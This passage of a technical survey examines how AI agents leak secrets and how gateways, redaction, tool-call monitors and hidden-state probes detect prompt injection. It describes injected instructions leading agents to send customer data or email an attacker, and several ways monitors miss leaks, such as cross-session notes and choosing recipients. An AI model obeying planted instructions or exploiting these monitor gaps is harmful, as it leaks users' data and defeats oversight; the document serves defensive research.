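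A gateway can also keep some secrets away from the agent. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source product from the security company Tuskira that checks every call against a profile and keeps passwords and other credentials out of the agent's configuration. An agent can't disclose a password it never reads, so this reduces the chance of a password leak like the one Udinmwen described.

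Redaction extends this idea to other data. Le Fil IA's *Sécuriser les appels d'outils des agents avec Skyflow et Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how Amazon's gateway for agents can use Skyflow's software to replace sensitive details with reversible tokens. The software recognises details such as names, email addresses, card numbers and dates of birth. It can replace a customer's name in a tool result before the agent sees it, then restore the name in a later call to a tool that needs it. The agent works with the token in between, much as the planner in FIDES works with the name of a variable.

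A price ceiling isn't on that list. If the manufacturer added a detector for it, the purchasing assistant would see only a token in place of the figure, so it couldn't describe the figure as "a little over four million". It also couldn't compare the figure with suppliers' prices, so another program would have to. The resulting choice of suppliers would still reveal something about the ceiling.

Restoring the original values creates another risk. Companies configure Skyflow's protection for each tool separately, but the assistant uses the same email tool to write to the legal department and to Brandt. If the gateway restored the ceiling in every email, a message to Brandt that contained the token would leak the exact figure. The gateway would need to check the recipient before restoring anything.

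Some vendors instead remove data from the model's context based on who will receive the message. When Microsoft's Sales Development Agent replies to a customer, software outside the model first removes unrelated or sensitive information about other deals. If the software removes the right information, this can prevent the agent from leaking it through either copying or rewording.

A gateway can inspect only the calls that pass through it. It would miss a browser loading an image from Copilot's answer, or a coding agent uploading screenshots from an employee's command line. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* therefore argues for controls beyond the gateway, including on outgoing connections. DLP on the employee's laptop could detect some of these uploads.

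DLP doesn't need access to the model's hidden states, so a company can use it with a closed model rented from another firm. DLP can also use the company's own customer records and staff lists, which the model's developer doesn't have. And it can leave a record for investigators. Microsoft, for example, automatically turns on auditing for each agent a company creates in Agent 365. If the purchasing assistant sent Brandt the ceiling, such a record could help the manufacturer discover the leak before it next negotiated a price, even if no detector had flagged it.

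## Can a monitor of tool calls tell where their contents came from?

A log of the purchasing assistant's run might show that it opened the contract, fetched three web pages and then emailed Brandt, but it wouldn't show whether anything in the email came from the contract. A monitor that sees only the calls, their arguments and their results has to infer this from the order of the calls, similarities between texts, or a guess at what the agent would have done without the contract.

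### Rules about the order of calls

The simplest monitor doesn't examine content. The manufacturer could forbid the assistant to email anyone outside the company once it has read a contract. Ordinary code can enforce this rule because any violation happens at a specific point in a single run. If the code recognises every tool that reads contracts and every tool that reaches outsiders, it can block these emails, so the assistant can't use them to leak the price ceiling, whether by copying it, rewording it, or choosing particular suppliers.

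But the employee asked for quotes, and the rule prevents the assistant from requesting any. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check, which looks mainly for a path from a source to a sink. It flagged 94 of 140 harmless scenarios in which the agent used both a source and a sink but carried nothing from one to the other.

A rule about order can also miss leaks. Suppose the assistant saves the ceiling in a note and emails it to Brandt a week later, in a new session. If the monitor checks each session separately, it won't flag the email, because the contract doesn't appear in that session.

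### Learning what a hijacked run looks like

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small neural network to detect from a log whether planted text had taken over an agent. For each step, a ready-made text encoder converts the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the agent's stated reasoning into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the addresses and links in the arguments, including whether an email address lies outside the user's known contacts and organisation. From these numbers, the network classifies the run as compromised or not, and labels each step as harmless, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or an attack that the agent resisted.

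In one training example, a banking agent looks up loan fees. The result includes a supposed policy with an instruction to send customer data to an outside "audit" address. The arguments of the lookup call are still harmless. At the next step, the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, and the number that records outside addresses changes from 0 to 1. DriftNet learns to connect the suspicious result with the unusual action that follows it.

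Llama 3.3 70B generated the 12,536 synthetic runs in the dataset, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical work. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs whose task templates did not appear in training. DriftNet caught 763 of the 775 successful attacks and flagged 14 of the other 947 runs. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent read an injected instruction but did not follow it.

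These results give an F1 score of 0.983. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A simpler classifier, which used features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients, caught only 58% of the attacks. It did worst when the agent obeyed the attacker for a step or two and then returned to its task, catching 11% of those attacks compared with DriftNet's 99%.

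Part of DriftNet's score may come from how the runs are grouped. Each run takes place in an invented setting with its own user, organisation and contacts, and runs from the same setting tend to belong to the same category. Knowing only the setting is enough to classify 86.9% of runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common category. DriftNet reads names and addresses, so it could use them to recognise the setting. But that can't explain how it identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. The runs were short, with 3 to 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test attackers who knew about the detector.

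Even a perfect version of DriftNet wouldn't show where an email's contents came from. If the assistant told Brandt the ceiling just to be helpful, the run would count as harmless under the definitions DriftNet learned, because it contains no planted instruction.

### Tracing text back to a source

NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' system, tries to identify which source influenced which sink. It builds a provenance graph from the log of a finished run. Each node is a tool call, and the connections record how a source's content could have reached later calls. When an agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels too and restores them when the agent retrieves the text, so it could connect last week's note to the contract.

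For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the arguments. It starts with a random marker that it added to the source's text, since finding the marker in an outgoing message is strong evidence of copying. It then looks for overlapping strings. To catch rewording, it converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them:

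$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

NeuroTaint normally counts a similarity of at least 0.60 as a match. One sentence barely affects the embedding of a long contract, so NeuroTaint also splits the source into chunks and compares each one with the message.

Comparing texts by meaning might connect "we have a little over four million" to the contract, which a search for "4.2 million" would miss. But a request for pump housings resembles a contract for pump housings whether or not it mentions the ceiling. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 14 harmless scenarios in which the message only shared a topic with the source, and it flagged all 14.

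If NeuroTaint finds no match, it tests for an implicit flow. It replaces the source's result with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still make the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint treats the call as influenced by the source. This counterfactual test depends on the model predicting the agent's behaviour correctly.

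### NeuroTaint against a FIDES-style baseline

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, which they built from 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from a source is supposed to reach a sink or influence how the sink is used. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522. The table gives the main types of scenario.

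| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint flagged | Baseline flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content carried to another session or agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source influences the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Harmless: source and sink unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Harmless: same topic only | 14 | 14 | 9 |

The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above the baseline. The baseline also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES is designed to block calls that could break a policy, not to determine whether a source influenced a particular call. The tradeoff is that it blocks some harmless calls, and TaintBench counts each of these as a classification error.

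The results are better evidence for NeuroTaint, but the types of flow in TaintBench closely match the checks that NeuroTaint performs. On two benchmarks that other researchers built, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and 0.760 each on part of ToolEmu). However, those benchmarks test whether an agent did something unsafe, not where its data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent logs, found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to action.

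TaintBench's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do, which may differ from what the agent did. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the main test, the share of flows NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the data reached a sink. The scoring still counts those scenarios as misses.

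NeuroTaint examines a run only after it has finished, and takes an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of the run. The manufacturer could use it to learn that an email to Brandt probably drew on the contract, but only after Brandt had received the email.

### Would the assistant have emailed Adler anyway?

The counterfactual test can miss a leak through the choice of suppliers, where the emails contain nothing about the ceiling. With a ceiling of 4.2 million euros, the assistant emails Adler and Brandt but not Corvo. Suppose NeuroTaint finds no similar text, removes the contract and tests whether the assistant would still have emailed Adler and Brandt. Without a ceiling to apply, the assistant might well have emailed all three suppliers. NeuroTaint would then report no influence, because the assistant would have emailed Adler and Brandt anyway. The contract changed only whether the assistant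 emailed Corvo, and the log contains no call to Corvo to test.

Fenton's program hides a leak from a taint tracker in much the same way, by skipping an assignment. If the assistant would instead have stopped to ask the employee for the ceiling when the contract was missing, NeuroTaint would flag both emails. NeuroTaint's result therefore depends on how the assistant handles a missing contract, even though that handling doesn't affect what Adler and Brandt can learn.

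A better test would change the ceiling and compare the complete set of emails:

| Ceiling in the contract | Suppliers emailed |
|---|---|
| 3.8 million | None |
| 4.0 million | Adler |
| 4.2 million | Adler and Brandt |
| 4.7 million | Adler, Brandt and Corvo |

Comparing any two rows shows that the emails depend on the ceiling. This comparison defines noninterference, so a monitor that tried only a few ceilings could still miss the leak. An agent that chooses partly at random may send different emails under the same ceiling, so the monitor would need several runs for each ceiling. It would also need simulated tools to avoid emailing real suppliers.

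Removing one source at a time can also fail when two sources contain the same information. If the ceiling is in both the contract and a saved note, the assistant can still use one when the monitor removes the other, so neither appears to have any influence.

Even if a monitor correctly identifies where a tool call's contents came from, it has shown only that the source influenced the call. The contract should influence which parts the assistant asks for, and the company may be happy for suppliers to know that. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it, since a false note can cause an action without justifying it. To identify a leak, a monitor also has to determine what the recipient can learn from the call and whether the recipient is entitled to learn it.

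*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects planted instructions by testing whether the agent would make the same call without the user's request. Before a call runs, MELON gives the model the same tool results again, with a neutral prompt in place of the request. If the model makes nearly the same call, something in the results probably caused it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a prompt-based defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, while the agent completed 68.7% of its tasks. MELON would probably miss an accidental leak, because the model has no reason to email Brandt without the user's request for quotes.

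### Writing the answer again without the secret

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses estimates of influence to reduce label creep. Suppose an agent reads the private contract and a public delivery guide, then drafts an email that needed only the guide. A conservative system would label the email private. The paper's method instead looks for a less restrictive label whose documents are enough to produce a similar answer.

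The model first drafts an answer from all the documents. The system then leaves out the documents with more restrictive labels and measures how well the remaining ones predict the same draft. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the draft's $i$-th token, the draft's perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

A higher perplexity means the draft is harder to predict. If leaving out the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, the system treats them as unnecessary. The model then writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone, and the system returns it with the less restrictive label.

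Rewriting the answer is essential because the estimate can be badly wrong about a short secret. Suppose a draft email has 100 tokens, one of which gives away the ceiling. With the contract, the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2. Without the contract, the probability of the revealing token falls to 0.001, and the perplexity becomes

$$\left(0.5^{99} \times 0.001\right)^{-1/100} \approx 2.13$$

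The increase is only 0.13. With a tolerance of 0.2, which Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent tests, the system would treat the contract as unnecessary even though the draft contains the ceiling. Labelling that draft public would leak the ceiling. If the model instead writes a new email without the contract, it can't copy or reword the ceiling, provided the ceiling isn't also in the prompt or a mislabelled document. A mistaken estimate may make the new email less useful, but it doesn't put the contract back into the model's context.

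The tests used Llama 2, which is now very old. In 20 agent conversations where a less restrictive label was possible, the smaller version of the model found such a label in 17 conversations and the larger version in 19. A harder test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. Given all the relevant articles, the smaller version found the less restrictive label in 57% of the 647 cases where one existed. In about 23% of the cases where it loosened a label, it left out an article that the answer needed. The method also requires extra model calls. It needs few when there are two labels, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents if each has its own label.

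The guarantee covers the content of the new answer, but the choice of documents can still leak information because the system bases it on the first draft, which the model wrote with the contract in view. Suppose the purchasing assistant drafts requests for quotes to Adler and Brandt, and a message telling Corvo that its price is above the company's limit. The system finds that the model could have written the two requests without the contract, so it rewrites and sends them. The message to Corvo depends on the contract, so it keeps its private label and the policy blocks it. Adler and Brandt receive emails and Corvo doesn't, which reveals the same information about the limit as before.

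Whenever the system chooses among $k$ labels, an outsider who sees the result may learn up to $\log_2 k$ bits. A company can avoid this by fixing the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when the answer's label is already known, the system can skip the search and retrieve only the documents that label permits. To protect the ceiling completely, the assistant would also have to choose the recipients without using the contract, so it might write to all three suppliers.

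### Comparing each message with the secrets

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that checks outgoing messages against private records. FlowSeal starts with a list of records, each with its owner and permitted recipients. Code outside the agent intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on.

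When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal checks the recipient. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to those on a blacklist. For anyone else, it gives a separate language model the proposed message and the records that the recipient isn't allowed to see. This model answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It doesn't receive the agent's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check.

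Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal on personal assistants that hold someone's private information while another person tries to obtain it through ordinary requests. In one set of tests, an assistant protected only by a detailed prompt disclosed 52.2% of the sensitive items, compared with 0.5% when it used FlowSeal. Assistants with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best prompt-based defence.

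These results depend on the separate model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed all such messages, the assistant disclosed 24.9% of the sensitive items.

FlowSeal can catch some implicit flows. In another set of tests, the assistant had to remove false entries from a list of claims about a person, so the entries it kept revealed which claims were true. FlowSeal reduced disclosure from 75.6% to 2.3%. The separate model could compare the claims with the private records because the claims were written on the page. The purchasing assistant's request to Adler contains nothing about the ceiling, and there is no message to Corvo to inspect, so FlowSeal would probably allow that leak.

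Shim and colleagues prove that a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the separate model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof establishes that the check takes place, but not that its answer is right. They identify rewording as the model's main weakness. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced disclosure from 34.7% to zero, but the researchers counted only facts disclosed word for word, so the test couldn't detect reworded leaks.

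FlowSeal can also be too restrictive. Under FlowSeal, the assistant shared only 32.7% of the items that the owner was willing to let it share, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences tested. One reason is that it asked the owner for consent less often.

Costa and colleagues describe a policy engine in FIDES that checks labels deterministically before a consequential call runs, and Kolluri and colleagues describe the same kind of control. Shim and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they also claim that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model.

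FIDES can block a message to Brandt if it carries the contract's label, whatever the message contains. FlowSeal instead uses a model to check whether the message reveals the contract's contents, so it can allow a harmless request for a quote, but also a leak that the model misses. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, so their results don't show which system leaks less.

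## Do hidden states show that an agent has read an injected instruction?

NeuroTaint and FlowSeal use the text that passes into and out of an agent. A company that runs an open model itself can also read the model's hidden states. Researchers have trained probes on these states to detect when an agent has just read planted instructions.

Such a probe is a rough substitute for an integrity label. FIDES labels every outside web page untrusted, whatever the page contains, so it blocks many harmless actions. If a probe could reliably detect which pages contain commands, the purchasing assistant could act on ordinary product pages and stop only at the one containing an instruction to reveal its maximum budget.

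But the probe covers less than the label. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something its user didn't request. If an attacker changed Brandt's email address on a web page, the page would contain no instruction, so even a perfect injection probe wouldn't flag it. FIDES would still label the address untrusted.

### How a probe learns to detect exposure

The approach began with TaskTracker (Abdelnabi et al., 2025), which compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside data and looks for a change that suggests the model has drifted from the user's task. Both measurements come from the same conversation, so an unusually long or short conversation can't explain the difference.

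Newer probes read a single hidden state. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models. Each probe's score, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, estimates from the hidden state $h$ at one layer how likely it is that the agent has just read an injection. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average of

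$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

over the training examples, where $y$ is 1 for an injection and 0 otherwise. For a score of 0.82, the penalty is 0.20 if there was an injection and 1.71 if there wasn't, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The probe reads the hidden state where the agent's turn opens, before the model has written any reasoning or a tool call.

The label $y$ depends only on the most recent tool result. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads three items in this order:

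| Latest tool result | Label |
|---|---|
| The company's contract | 0 |
| Brandt's page, with a planted request for the budget | 1 |
| The company's delivery schedule | 0 |

The label returns to 0 at the third step even though the planted request is still in the context and could influence the assistant. In FIDES, the context would stay untrusted.

Dong and colleagues also tried two other labels with one of the models, Qwen3-8B. A probe trained to detect an injection anywhere earlier in the context had an AUROC of 0.874 to 0.932 across unseen settings, and one trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891. The original label gave 0.959 to 0.976. Probes on a single hidden state are therefore more accurate at detecting what the agent has just read than at detecting what it read earlier or predicting what it will do later. An application can partly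 compensate by keeping a record of earlier alarms.

### Eight models on AgentDojo

Dong and colleagues collected runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. They created 92 usable settings by combining its four simulated applications with four system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and six templates for planted text. They trained each probe on eight settings and tested it on 16 that shared no application, system prompt or template with the training data.

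On these unseen settings, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions in the same hidden states averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Model size made little difference. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest score, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored 0.977 in the main text and 0.960 in an appendix. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on the test data. That layer ranged from the second of 32 in one model to the 92nd of 93 in another, so a company would have to find the right layer for its own model using separate examples.

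The probes also worked on data from outside the benchmark. A probe for Qwen3-8B, trained on AgentDojo, scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks. Another probe, trained on English runs, scored 0.940 on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo.

When Qwen3-8B processed transcripts of other models' runs, a probe on its hidden states did about as well as probes trained on those models' own hidden states. A company that rents a closed model could therefore monitor it by running a small open model over its transcripts.

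The signal gets weaker as the agent writes. The table shows the best layer's AUROC on the unseen settings for probes trained at different points in the agent's turn.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of the turn | 0.973–0.980 | 0.925–0.944 |
| After the reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

An injection probe therefore performs worst at the sink, where a taint tracker checks its labels. To use the probe's score there, the application would have to save it earlier and look it up when the tool call arrives.

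### The gap between encoding and acting

A model's hidden states can encode that it has read an injected instruction even when the model goes on to obey it. The probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.976, but attacks succeeded in 24.1% of the runs in which the model read planted text. The probe for GLM-5.2 scored 0.949, and attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of such runs. Dong and colleagues call this mismatch the knowledge–action gap.

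The researchers found the signal even in the base versions of two Qwen models, which had learned to predict text but hadn't yet been trained as assistants. Probes on these models scored 0.964 and 0.945. The researchers suggest that assistant training doesn't reliably connect the signal to safe behaviour.

To see where the connection fails, they had GPT-5.4 examine 634 moments at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. In 31% of them, the model's written reasoning didn't mention any risk. In 47%, the reasoning recognised the risk but the model failed to respond safely. In the remaining 22%, the model rejected the injection and acted safely. These proportions come from a vulnerable model in some of the hardest settings, and they depend on GPT-5.4's judgment alone.

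Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the application begins the model's reasoning with a short passage saying that the model has just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. The application adds the same passage on the next three turns. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the hardest settings, followed by the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

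| Defence | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 / 65.6 | 44.0 / 70.6 | 34.6 / 92.4 |
| Reminder with every tool result | 18.2 / 68.0 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Passage on every turn | 3.6 / 54.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 |
| Passage when the probe fires | 2.9 / 69.1 | 7.0 / 66.8 | 0.0 / 89.7 |

On Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder with every tool result reduced the rate from 34.6% to 0.1%, so the fall to zero, though the most striking result, is little evidence of the probe's value. On the other two models, the passage worked much better than the reminder, but it protected them about equally well whether or not the probe controlled it. The probe helped by limiting the side effects, since the models completed fewer ordinary tasks when the passage was used on every turn.

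The remaining failures show that a model's actions can depart from its reasoning. In one, a user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model began its reasoning with the warning, kept to the user's question and chose a restaurant. It then wrote a tool call that sent an email to the attacker's address.

### What the signal might represent

To find out what information in the hidden state the probe uses, Dong and colleagues wrote 128 possible explanations, such as "a tool output contains a directive about how I should respond". At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a choice between each explanation and its opposite, and measured the probability the model gave to each option. They ranked the explanations by how closely these probabilities followed the probe's scores and how well they predicted real injections.

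The directive in a tool output ranked first for Qwen3-8B. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection ranked first for no model and 87th for Gemma-4-31B. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the top explanation was that planted instructions might be affecting the model's own next step. Dong and colleagues suggest that a link between the signal and planning makes a model safer. This is only a hypothesis, because the comparison covers just eight models, which differ in many other ways. The rankings are also correlations, so they can't show that any of these ideas affects what a model does.

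### Seven numbers that ignore the model

Kale and Vishwanath found a much simpler way to get a high score on this kind of test. They trained a classifier on seven numbers that involve no hidden states:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
- the number of tool results so far
- whether the latest message is a tool result
- the length of the whole prompt
- the length of the latest tool result
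- the combined length of all tool results

This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones.

The standard test takes most of its harmless examples from other moments in the attacked runs. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make a tool result longer, so a classifier can learn that a long result at the third step tends to mean an attack. A classifier given only the four numbers that describe the position in the conversation scored 0.80 to 0.86.

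A fairer test compares each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the planted text. For the purchasing assistant, the twin would be the moment after it fetched Brandt's page in a run where nobody had added the request for the budget. On this test, the seven-number classifier's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

The probes did better than that. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six models with Dong and colleagues' method. In familiar applications, the median AUROC was 0.99 on the standard test but only 0.87 against clean twins. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

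They also flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes, which keep the formatting of the attacker's request but replace its text with a routine notice, such as news that a planning review has moved to Friday. They flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, which are common in office email, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

### Training with matched negatives

The remedy is to train the probe on the cases that confuse it. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless examples: clean runs, which include the twins, and look-alikes. These matched negatives share an attack's position or formatting but lack the attacker's request. The researchers also added attacks without special formatting, so that the probe couldn't treat formatting as the sign of an attack.

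The table gives the median percentage of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold. A good probe would flag little of the first three kinds and nearly all of the last.

| Text the agent has read | Standard, familiar apps | Matched, familiar apps | Standard, new apps | Matched, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
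| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Part of the improvement comes from a different way of fitting the probe. Using that method on the original data reduced the share of twins flagged in familiar applications from 80% to 59%, and adding the new examples reduced it to 17%. The training data needs both twins and look-alikes, because when only twins were added, the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes.

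In new applications, false alarms stayed rare but the probe missed more attacks. It flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, partly because its scores were lower overall and so reached the default threshold less often. Performance also varied greatly between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the new probe caught 96% of attacks for Qwen3-8B and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. For four of the six models, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that the probe missed.

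A better threshold solves much of the problem without new training data. Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, then measured the share of successful attacks each probe flagged. In familiar applications, the standard probe flagged a median of 79% and the new probe 95%. In new applications, the figures were 80% and 82%.

When they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic instead, the standard probe caught more than the new one (87% compared with 74%). So the case for matched negatives is strong when a company deploys a probe in an application the probe was trained on, but in other applications it depends on the model and threshold.

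Detecting injected instructions may not require hidden states. A simple filter that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool result, trained on the same improved data, caught every successful attack in familiar applications for the median model. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account details within each application, so both the filter and the probe may have learned to recognise an address or account number. In new applications, where those details differ, the filter caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe 82% when both kept their old thresholds. When the thresholds were set on the new application's traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%.

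### Which findings survive

Kale and Vishwanath's results weaken the claim that a high AUROC on unseen settings shows how well hidden states encode exposure to an injected instruction. Dong and colleagues' strictest test used new applications, templates and system prompts, but the attacks still came at predictable moments and made the tool results longer.

Dong and colleagues considered the possibility of shortcuts and found that the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added training examples. They took this as a sign that the probe relied less on quirks of the training data. That argument works for quirks that are absent from the test data, but it can't rule out a shortcut that works equally well on both sets, as position and length do here.

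The same doubt applies to the "knowledge" in the knowledge–action gap. If a probe detects an injection partly from the point the conversation has reached, its score overstates how clearly the model represents the injection. The base models' scores have this weakness too.

However, some of the signal is real. The median AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins is well above that of the seven numbers, and using matched negatives raises it to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones. The results of the probe-triggered defence also remain valid, because Dong and colleagues measured them by counting successful attacks and completed tasks. An unnecessary alarm in that defence only adds some extra reasoning.

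Kale and Vishwanath's largest model had 31 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well probes on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would do against clean twins. They also read hidden states only before the agent's reply, so they didn't test whether the real part of the signal fades once the agent has written a tool call.

### Probes in products

Companies already use probes in products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes prompt injection probes that run across many of its products. They inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Claude Code's default mode combines the probes with a separate classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

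Every instance of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses the probes, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The card also shows that both layers were on in the 129 browser scenarios, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5, so we can't tell from that result how much the probes contributed. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic describes classifiers that detect hidden commands, including ones in manipulated images, and adjust the model's behaviour when they find one. This is closer to Dong and colleagues' defence than to a simple block.

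Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's products as an example of probes on hidden states. Anthropic's description of these safeguards doesn't specify the probes' input, so the products are weaker evidence that probing hidden states works in practice than readers might assume from the word "probe".

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed activation probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This shows that activation monitoring is practical at scale, but not that it can detect injections, because these probes detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks.

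Google's researchers also tested combining a probe with a language model. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. The language model classifies only the prompts with scores in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this combination had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in the errors was large.

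Long inputs caused the most trouble. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. Probes that scored a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch of text missed far fewer. Dong and colleagues' probe avoids this averaging because it reads one position, but their runs had a limit of 32,000 tokens. Google's long prompts typically had hundreds of thousands, and an agent that works for hours can accumulate as many.

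### Ten attacks in a million

If an agent reads a million tool results and ten contain attacks, a probe with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches at most ten attacks. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.001% or lower for false alarms not to outnumber catches.

Kale and Vishwanath assume a much higher rate of attacks, one in every hundred tool results. A million tool results would then include 10,000 attacks, and a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about as many false alarms as real ones. They say their assumption is close to an estimate for prompt injections in job applicants' CVs, but higher than estimates for web pages. The same probe could therefore be useful for screening CVs but raise almost only false alarms on an agent that browses the web.

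How much 10,000 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. A second language model that took one second per alarm would check them all in under three hours. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 167 hours. If the application blocked the agent at every alarm, it would interrupt 10,000 harmless tasks to stop at most ten attacks.

A second check can sharply reduce the number of false alarms. If it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, about 100 false alarms remain. But the errors may well be related, because both checks could flag a harmless email that asks its reader to send a file by noon. The second check also can't catch an attack that the probe missed, since it runs only on what the probe flags.

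The probe's threshold affects how much time the second check takes. At the default threshold in familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million tool results to a second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. The probe trained with matched negatives would send 74,000, taking about 21 hours. At the stricter threshold, each probe would send about 20,000.

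A company also can't assume that a false-positive rate measured in one application will hold in another. At thresholds that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the improved probe flagged 1% to 7% in new applications, depending on the model, and the standard probe flagged 2% to 11%. For an agent that reads a million normal results, a rate of 7% instead of 1% means 60,000 more false alarms.

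### Exposure is not disclosure

An injection probe detects that an agent has read a planted instruction, but reading one is neither necessary nor sufficient for a leak. The purchasing assistant might read the request on Brandt's page for its budget, ignore it, and email an ordinary request for a quote. The probe would correctly fire, but blocking the email wouldn't prevent a leak. In Dong and colleagues' runs with GLM-5.2, about 249 of every 250 attacks that reached the model failed. Many of AgentDojo's planted instructions don't ask for private data. One tells the agent to change a password, and another tells it to recommend a particular hotel.

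Accidental leaks, such as PixelLeak and those in Cyberhaven's test, involve no planted instruction for the probe to detect.

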